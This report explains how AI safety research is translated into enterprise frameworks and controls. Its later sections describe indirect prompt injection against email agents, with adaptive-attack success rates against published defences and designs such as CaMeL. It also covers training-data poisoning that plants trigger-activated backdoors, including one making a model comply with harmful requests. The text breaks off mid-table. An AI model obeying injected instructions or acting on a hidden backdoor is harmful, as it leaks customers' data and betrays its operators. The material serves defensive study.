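# Which AI safety research becomes enterprise controls, and which does not

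## Frameworks, controls and how to tell whether a finding was adopted

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. Few organisations that use AI draw on this research directly. A bank that wants to know what safeguards a chatbot needs is more likely to consult a framework, which is a published set of risks, recommended actions or requirements for managing AI. Government agencies, international standards bodies, communities of security specialists and companies that sell AI all write frameworks.

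Some research findings appear in these documents only in a list of dangers, while others become controls. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and show to an auditor, such as a permission limit, a test or a review step.

### From a finding to a requirement

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders, and the chatbot sometimes gives one customer another customer's personal details.

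Research has found that language models can memorise their training data. In its guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that models under attack have revealed sensitive information from their training data, and that the danger may extend to data that appeared in only a few training samples. A finding of this kind shows that something can happen, but the shop still does not know whether its own chatbot reveals training data, or what to do if it does.

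A finding becomes a named risk when a framework makes it a category. NIST lists "Data Privacy" among twelve risks of generative AI, and its description covers the leakage, unauthorised use and de-anonymisation of personal information. The shop can now add this risk to its own list and make somebody responsible for it, though naming a risk doesn't commit anyone to a particular step.

A recommended action gives an organization a step to take. For example, in the same guide NIST suggests red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) to check whether the system reveals training data or personal and confidential information. NIST does not specify how often to do this or how many leaks are too many.

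To turn that into a control, the shop has to make its own decisions. It might configure the chatbot to fetch only the logged-in customer's records, and have a tester try to obtain another customer's records before each release. Both measures leave evidence, the first in the configuration and the second in the test log.

An auditable requirement is one that an outside examiner can judge an organisation to have met or failed. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 contains such requirements. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that an organisation seeking certification must carry out a risk assessment and assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect people. An auditor visiting the shop might ask to see the risk assessment that mentions leaks, the control the shop chose in response and the records of its use. The standard governs how the organisation runs its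 processes, so a certificate does not guarantee that the chatbot keeps secrets.

The research was about data stored inside the model, but the permission limit protects data that the chatbot looks up while it is running. Both failures count as data privacy problems, so a shop could pass its audit with a sound control against one and nothing against the other.

### Developers and deployers

That gap exists largely because one organisation, the developer, trains the model and another, the deployer, uses it. The shop is a deployer, and deployers usually have no access to the model's training data or its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves).

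If the chatbot discloses an order record it has just fetched, the shop can fix this by limiting what the chatbot may fetch. The shop depends on the developer for a fix if the model repeats personal data it memorised in training, because the developer can clean the data and retrain the model. The shop can filter the answers, probe the model from outside or change supplier, but it may not know what to probe for because, as NIST notes, most developers do not disclose their specific data sources.

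Much safety research assumes the access that a model's developer has, since a method may require searching the training data or reading the model's internal state. If a framework recommends such a method to everyone, most of its readers may be unable to use it. In its generative AI guide, NIST warns that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers, and leaves each organisation to work out which apply. It also suggests contract clauses that allow deployers to evaluate a supplier's processes, which would partly address the problem.

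The division of labour was still unsettled in late 2026. In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents (AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, in pursuit of a goal), but noted that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. In November, NIST reported on a workshop about AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work included clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

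A single organisation can also fall on both sides of the line. A shop that further trains a purchased model on its own customer emails takes on part of the developer's role, including the memorisation problem. A company that downloads an open-weight model has the weights but seldom the original training data. The frameworks also use different terms for these roles. According to Dhiman, the roles are providers, deployers, importers and distributors in the European Union's AI Act, and providers, producers, customers and partners in ISO/IEC 42001.

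### The families of frameworks

Only some official documents about AI safety can supply controls. West, Hubbard and Friedman's comparison for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law separates operational frameworks, such as those of NIST and ISO, from high-level governance documents, such as the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments stated shared concerns about advanced AI. A company can work through an operational framework item by item, but can do little with a declaration.

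**NIST**, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, cannot make companies follow its guidance on AI. It released the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on 26 January 2023, as directed by a 2020 act of Congress, after workshops and two drafts for public comment. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and legal duties, and applies across the other three. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong with it, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, which an organisation can use to structure its own policy.

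NIST adds detail to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or setting. One profile, the 2024 guide to generative AI, attaches more than 200 suggested actions, by Dhiman's count, to the framework's subcategories. The leak test is numbered MS-2.10-001, which places it under "measure", in the subcategory on privacy. NIST also plans a profile for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026, according to its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is preparing AI additions to Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, as the NIST researcher Martin Stanley explained in an interview for GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What’s Next for Federal AI Standards*. Those additions would bring NIST's AI guidance closer to the controls that security teams already operate.

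The NIST framework is voluntary and has no certification, but Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law also recognised it, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

**ISO/IEC 42001.** The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and records. Dhiman describes it as the first certifiable standard of its kind for AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the established standard for information security, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. To be certified, an organisation hires an accredited body to audit it. The certificate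 typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between. Companies use it mostly as proof for customers, who can ask for the certificate when they cannot inspect a supplier's AI practices.

**OWASP.** The Open Worldwide Application Security Project is a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses. Its GenAI Security Project, an open community with more than 30,000 members according to OWASP (2026), publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend. Sensitive information disclosure, the shop's problem, is second. Excessive agency, giving an AI system more power to act than its task requires, is third.

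Each entry in OWASP's LLM Top 10 describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests mitigations (Real Python, *OWASP LLM Top 10*). The advice on excessive agency is fairly concrete and includes reducing the tools an agent can use and the permissions those tools have (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for agents, and Utter (2026) describes the split as between the model and what it executes (*OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*). Both lists are voluntary, and developers and security teams use them as checklists when they design or review an application.

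**Vendor frameworks.** Companies that sell models and cloud services publish their own guidance. Google has its Secure AI Framework, and Microsoft issues recommendations alongside its security products. *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment* (Blake, 2026) reports that both advise applying "zero trust" to AI, which means checking every interaction instead of assuming that anything inside the system is safe. Customers can ignore this guidance unless a contract requires them to follow it. Its practical advantage is that the vendor can build a recommended safeguard into the product as a setting. However, vendors also have an interest in recommending safeguards that they sell.

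**Law and supervision.** The EU AI Act is binding, and its duties depend on how AI is used. Uses that it classes as high-risk require, for example, human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Dhiman). Guidance can also influence companies without becoming law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework describes its list of controls as illustrative (OCC 2026), but banks have a strong reason to read it because their examiners will be reading it.

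### From "AI" to "SI"

The name for AI in NIST documents changes during 2026. On 29 September 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The stated reason is to "reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The accompanying fact sheet adds that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

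The order defines "superintelligence" (SI) using the existing definition of AI in US law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Even a simple credit-scoring model therefore counts as SI, though researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Likewise, the "SI agents" that NIST and its partner agencies define in their October practices are what most people call AI agents.

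NIST acted quickly on the order. Its topic page, *Super intelligence*, cites it and explains that the agency is updating its communications to match. NIST's centre for evaluating advanced models had already changed its name in 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the announcement uses the term "SI systems" throughout.

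The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order applies to new material and leaves earlier regulations, contracts and technical documents unchanged. The 2023 framework and the 2024 profile therefore still refer to AI. Wiley also expects problems if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and company policies. A search for "AI agent" can already miss the newest federal guidance on AI agents, which makes it slightly harder to trace research into frameworks.

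### Levels of adoption

A four-step scale makes it possible to compare how far different findings have travelled. The right-hand column applies it to the shop's chatbot.

| Level | What the framework contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the finding | No mention of leaked data |
| 1 | The risk, by name | "Data privacy" in a list of risks |
| 2 | A control | The chatbot can fetch only the logged-in customer's records |
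| 3 | A control and a test of whether it works | The same limit, and an attempt before each release to get at another customer's records |

A recommended action counts as a control only if it is specific enough for an organisation to carry out and document. NIST's suggestion to establish policies for oversight functions, for instance, is too broad on its own. A test can itself be a control, but that does not automatically put it at level 3. The leak test in NIST's generative AI profile examines the chatbot, so taken alone it sits at level 2. Level 3 requires a check on the safeguard, in this case a test of whether the permission limit stops the leak. NIST's general advice to verify that security measures remain effective does not put every measure in the document at level 3.

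The scale records what a framework contains, but it is much weaker evidence of where the content came from. Research can shape a framework without being cited, through the experts who attend the workshops and comment on the drafts. It can also reach a framework through another document. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, says it shaped both the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and a draft security standard for the EU AI Act. A finding that reached them through the guide could easily have lost its attribution.

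The opposite mistake is to assume that a control came from a finding because it resembles one. Another action in the same NIST profile is to verify that duplicates have been removed from training data, but the motive is unclear from the document. It may have been privacy, since models memorise repeated text most readily and NIST files the action under privacy. It may instead, or also, have been the worry that a model trained on repetitive machine-made text becomes repetitive itself, since the action singles out synthetic data and its risk tag is "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". Even the leak test lacks the "Data Privacy" tag, so a reader who filtered the actions by that tag would miss it. The origin of OWASP's advice on permissions is also uncertain. The advice fits the research on prompt injection, but it is also an application of least privilege, a rule decades older than language models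 that gives a person or program only the access its task requires.

Published mappings between frameworks do not remove the uncertainty. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, which helps companies avoid duplicating work, but a link means only that somebody judged two items to be related. Dhiman adds that such mappings can mislead even about what the items have in common, because they present legal duties, voluntary suggestions and certification requirements as interchangeable.

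For the same reason, a higher level does not mean greater legal force. A voluntary checklist can reach level 3 on a finding that a binding law only names. The level also does not show whether anyone applies the control, and it applies to only one edition of one document. NIST is revising its 2023 framework, and in the July 2025 AI Action Plan the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A finding on one of those subjects could drop to level 0 in the next edition without any change in the evidence.

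## Prompt injection and limits on what agents may do

Suppose the shop turns its chatbot into an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. Anyone who emails the shop can then include instructions for the agent, which may follow them and send the attacker another customer's address. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instructions in material that the agent will read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the chat.

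Nobody has found a way to make a model ignore injected instructions every time, so researchers have worked on the system around the model as well as the model. Framework writers have mostly adopted the simplest advice about the system, which is to give an agent less power. They have adopted much less of the research on proving or testing that the limits hold.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

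A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a customer's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can add markers showing where the email begins and ends, but the model has only learned to follow them and may fail to.

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, so the database treats that text only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this solution does not carry over to language models. Parameterised queries rely on SQL's formal grammar, which lets a program tell a command from a value. Natural language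 has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper also cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably separated instructions from data inside the model.

Complete separation would also make agents less useful. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to take the amount and payee from that file. The file has to influence what the agent does, but only in the way the user intended.

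### From the first papers to OWASP and NIST

In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro showed that users could make applications built on GPT-3 abandon their task or reveal their hidden instructions. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that people other than the user could also attack, by putting instructions in the web pages and emails that models had begun to read. They demonstrated this indirect injection against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools and test applications of their own. The attacks could lead to data theft, fraud and false summaries of documents, but the paper did not estimate how often this would happen. Greshake and colleagues wrote that effective mitigations were lacking.

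The finding soon appeared in the frameworks. OWASP released the first version of its list for language model applications on 1 August 2023, according to the revision history in OWASP (2024), and prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions since, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. NIST followed in January 2024 with a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. That edition classed indirect prompt injection as an "abuse attack", in which an attacker repurposes a system for their own ends, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*.

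The next edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers the subject at greater length and also discusses agents. Slides by Vassilev, the lead author, list direct and indirect prompt injection among the main classes of attack on generative AI. The edition's index lets other documents refer to a particular attack or mitigation, and Vassilev expected it to help companies build products that check compliance. With shared labels, people who have never read the research can still use its findings in contracts and security tools.

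The taxonomy also lists mitigations for indirect injection. Cisco, whose director of AI and security co-wrote it, summarises them as training with human feedback, filtering the input, and using either a second model as a moderator or a method that inspects the model's internals. Cisco sells security products, so its summary may favour measures that customers can buy. Several of these measures did badly in retests that researchers published later.

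In November 2026, NIST released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102 (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. NIST intends it to inform other standards and later practice guides, so it is mainly a common vocabulary for people who write controls, and a company would find it hard to use as a checklist.

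### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. A good score shows that the defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker can see what failed and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences against attackers who could do this. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ran automated attackers that revised their attempts in response to results, and they held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Ten of the defences deal at least partly with prompt injection, and the other two mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content for themselves.

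| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

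Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of cases, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, and an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop could not. The rates therefore show that a determined attacker can get through, but they are a poor guide to the share of hostile emails that would succeed on an ordinary day. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

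*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker far less help. Its automated attacker was not told which defence it faced, received only success or failure as feedback, and had six rounds to improve. The paper tested ten defences with five models on tasks such as banking and travel booking. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. DataFilter let through 12.6% of fixed attacks and 33.4% of adapted ones, while Protect AI's filter let through 7.2% and 15.4%.

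The choice of model made a large difference. PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the adapted attacks when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any added defence would have appeared to work on that model. A company that buys a filter because of such a test may be paying for resistance its model already had. The filters also blocked legitimate material, and PIGuard and Protect AI's filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by between a quarter and a half.

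Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user describes the task less precisely. A request to change an address to a stated new one leaves the agent little to decide, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever can edit the list choose the action. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action open, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. Filters did not remove the difference once the attacker adapted. PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on the open requests and 17.3% on the fully specified ones. This matters for the shop because "answer today's emails" is an open request.

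Other groups have tested a wider range of models. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) covers six defences, nine open models and 576 scenarios. Ma and colleagues cite that work as evidence that existing defences fail when an agent carries out several steps with tools, which is how a shop would use one.

### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose the shop's filter misses 1% of injected emails and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. A filter that misses only 0.1% reduces the figure for 100 attempts to about 10%, but the attacker can raise it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails. Since emails cost almost nothing, the better filter mainly delays the attacker.

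Suppose the shop also removes the agent's permission to send data outside the company, so the agent writes drafts and an employee sends them. The chance that 100 attempts produce at least one successful injection is still 63%, but the agent can no longer send customer records to a stranger, even when an injection succeeds. It can still do harm inside the company, such as by writing a misleading draft that a hurried employee might send. The limit also has to cover every way of sending data out, including web requests, because an attacker will use any route the shop leaves open.

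Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on coding tasks with an adaptive attacker. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The measured 63.0% matches the invented 63% only by coincidence. If the attempts had been independent, as the formula assumes, the attacker would have succeeded in about 38% of cases after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Some cases probably resisted almost every attempt while others failed early. The formula overstated the danger here, though the attacker still succeeded in most cases after 100 attempts.

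### Separating commands from data

Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, and the low rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that some models resist well. Training lowers the number of successful attacks but cannot guarantee that the next one will fail. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Narisetty and colleagues note. Other researchers accept that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions and design the rest of the system so that those instructions cannot determine what happens.

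The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models and show untrusted text to only one of them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to send Ms Ito the delivery date from the courier's latest email.

1. A "privileged" model sees the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the email, extract the date, look up Ms Ito's address, send the message.
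2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the date. This model has no tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values and their tags against a policy, which allows or denies the action.

Hidden instructions in the courier's email may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only fill in a value, so it cannot add a step to the plan. An attacker might still corrupt a value inside a legitimate step. Willison's two models leave this danger open, and the tags address it. If the plan took the recipient's address from the email, for example, the tag would show that the address came from an outsider, and the policy could refuse to send anything to it.

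CaMeL's security comes from this structure, so it does not depend on whether a model recognises an attack. Under the conditions Debenedetti and colleagues set, injected text cannot change the order of steps or move data where the policy forbids. This guarantee covers only actions, so the delivery date could still be false. It also holds only if somebody has written the right policy and the employee's request is trustworthy, which it is not if the employee pastes in text from an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that some information could still leak indirectly.

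CaMeL's design reduces the number of tasks an agent completes and raises the cost of running it. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, against 84% for the undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. It also used almost three times as many tokens. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as "comparable", but Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL, the most effective defence in their tests overall, lost more completed tasks than any other defence on four of five models. Part of the difference may be because Ma and colleagues tested mostly small models.

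Designs that are easier to adopt give up some of the guarantee. Progent checks each tool call against rules on what the agent may do, and a company can add it without rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, where it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one handmade type. Ma and colleagues tested Progent on GPT-4o-mini with a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Another design, ROPE, also did well with a similar reduction, but several of its inventors, including Ma, ran the comparison.

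### The parts that became controls

The frameworks have adopted a set of separate safeguards rather than requiring organisations to build CaMeL. Security teams already used most of these safeguards for people and ordinary software.

Least privilege is the most widely adopted control. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP traces excessive agency to too many functions and permissions and too much autonomy, and excessive agency rose three places in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. For the shop, following the advice would mean giving the agent a tool that can read orders but not change them, and only the orders of the customer who wrote the email. Both limits have to be enforced outside the model. SC Media reports that OWASP warns developers against relying on hidden instructions as the only means of authorisation. The database therefore has to block access to other customers' orders, even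 if the system prompt tells the agent never to reveal them.

OWASP also wants a person to approve sensitive operations that cannot be reversed, according to Cyber Security News. The shop might let the agent look up orders on its own but require an employee to approve refunds. This protects the shop only if the employee checks the requests, and people often approve a machine's requests without checking them.

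NIST has been working on agent identity, which means giving agents their own credentials. If the shop's agent logs in with an employee's account, it can reach everything the employee can, and the records attribute its actions to the employee. A separate identity allows narrower permissions, a log that names the agent and a way to shut the agent out without locking out the employee. It doesn't stop an injection, since a manipulated agent still has valid credentials. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the second post in NIST's blog series on the subject, appeared on 27 October. As a blog post, it can influence designers but doesn't set requirements that an auditor could check.

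The newest of these controls, and the closest to CaMeL, is runtime enforcement, in which a separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, the standard defines the points at which an agent platform must let outside policies intervene, so that a company can use the same rules with different agents. The security company Zenity originally developed it, Forkast reports. Its backers released it in May 2026 as an open-source project that no single company controls, according to their announcement on Business Wire. OWASP took it over in September.

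The Agent Control Standard's draft version 0.1.0, which predates the move to OWASP, calls the checking program a Guardian Agent. When the shop's agent tries to use a tool, the platform sends the request to the Guardian, which returns one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The platform also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the ones before it, so later tampering is easier to detect.

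Every system that conforms to the draft must have these features. But the record of where each piece of data came from belongs to an optional part of the standard, which CaMeL and similar designs need, according to the draft. A company could therefore conform to the mandatory core and have a Guardian that receives an email address with no information about whether it came from the shop's records or from an attacker. The company also has to supply the rules, and if it uses a language model as the Guardian, an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

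Vendors and other associations are building similar layers. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced an open Agent Control Specification, which is separate from OWASP's standard but has the same initials. It defines where and how an agent's policies apply, whatever software the agent runs on, and provides for checks on the flow of information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, a draft that was open for review until July 2026, describes a system that intercepts and evaluates an agent's actions before they happen and includes an approval service. Forkast reports that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are working on standards for agents without formal coordination. These efforts share the general idea of checking actions outside the model, but two products that claim "ACS" support could follow different documents.

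### How well OWASP's position holds up

In the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and therefore to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the approach as "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

The evidence for OWASP's assumption is strong. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defences they tested, and in Anthropic's own tests the attack success rate rose steadily with the number of attempts. The main evidence against it is that some newer models resist most attacks, and that few prompt injection incidents appear in public records. But the assumption doesn't require attacks to succeed often. A single failure by an agent that can transfer money can cause a serious loss, and an attacker can usually try again.

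The evidence that a well-designed system will stay secure when its model is fooled is encouraging but thinner. In the AgentDojo tests by Ma and colleagues, the attack success rate against Progent, ROPE and a third design, DRIFT, stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request, including the open ones that filters handled badly. DRIFT partly relies on a language model to judge instructions, and adapted attacks more than doubled its failure rate on each of the three main models, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. This favours fixed rules over a second model as the final check. Still, the attacker in these tests had six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that designs of this kind had not yet undergone the systematic testing that broke the earlier defences. They said their own result for Progent was consistent with fixed rules being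 harder to beat but did not establish it.

Limits on permissions also have a weakness that better testing will not remove. An agent that handles refunds must be able to issue them, so an attacker who wants a refund does not need the agent to do anything forbidden. The shop can cap the amount, require approval above a certain sum and pay only to the card used for the purchase, but each restriction makes the agent less convenient. OWASP's position is therefore a sound way to limit the damage, but it does not make it safe to give an agent any power whose misuse the shop could not tolerate.

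### Levels of adoption and what was lost

| Family | Level | What an organisation finds there |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (adversarial machine learning taxonomy) | 2 | Classes of attack, with mitigations such as input filtering |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 0 | Requirements for managing risk in general |
| OWASP (LLM Top 10, 2026) | At least 2 | Limits on tools, functions and permissions, and approval for irreversible operations |
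| OWASP (Agent Control Standard, draft 0.1.0) | 2 | Checks before actions, and a log |
| Vendors (Microsoft's Agent Control Specification) | 2 | A common format for policies and their enforcement |
| Law (EU AI Act) | 0 | A general duty of cybersecurity for high-risk uses |

The zeros do not mean organisations can ignore prompt injection. An ISO auditor could reasonably ask why an email agent's risk assessment omits it, but the company has to supply the research finding itself.

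The largest loss between the research and the frameworks was the formal guarantee that certain outcomes cannot happen. CaMeL provides this guarantee by combining a plan that untrusted text cannot alter, tags on every value and a policy check before each action. The frameworks offer policy checks and sometimes tags, but as separate items that an organisation can adopt in any combination. Each reduces risk, but the guarantee requires all three. The frameworks may have left it out partly because a business may not accept an agent that finishes fewer tasks and uses nearly three times as many tokens. Many companies also buy finished agents and could not rebuild them around a new interpreter.

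Adaptive testing has also reached enterprise controls only in a weaker form, if at all. The research shows that a test result means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts, what the attacker knew and how far the attacker could adjust. A buyer who sees that a filter "blocks 99% of attacks" would need those details to know whether the figure came from testing against a fixed list of attacks. Conforming to the Agent Control Standard's core shows that a Guardian can intervene, but not that its rules stop an attacker.

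Permission limits are easier to test than filters, which makes level 3 a realistic aim for them. Testing a filter requires the shop to guess what attackers will write, but a tester can check the ban on sending data outside by assuming the model has already been fooled and submitting the forbidden request directly to the system that controls the agent's tools. If the request goes through by any route, the limit has failed.

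## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Prompt injection targets a model while it is running, whereas data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Even if the shop sets excellent limits on its email agent, the model it bought may already have a fault in its weights.

The fault that worries researchers most is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text, so if a rare phrase keeps appearing next to the same odd behaviour, the model learns to connect the two. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase, so the rest of the training does little to weaken the connection. The finished model answers customers normally until someone uses the phrase.

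Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that large datasets offered some protection against poisoning. They modelled an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even that share is more text than most attackers could plant.

### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training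 data.

The poisoned models produced gibberish when the trigger was present and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

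The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the trigger switched the output from English to German, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The team also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The trigger then made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

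These results have clear limits. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce faulty code or bypass safety measures. An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle, but this may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training dataset, roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up for the 13-billion-parameter model.

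Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. The developer's advantage does little for a company that never sees the training data.

### Why a percentage limit fails

Suppose a developer allows at most 0.001% of its training tokens to come from unchecked sources. Figures from the experiment can be used to test this hypothetical rule. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

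| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents that fit within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

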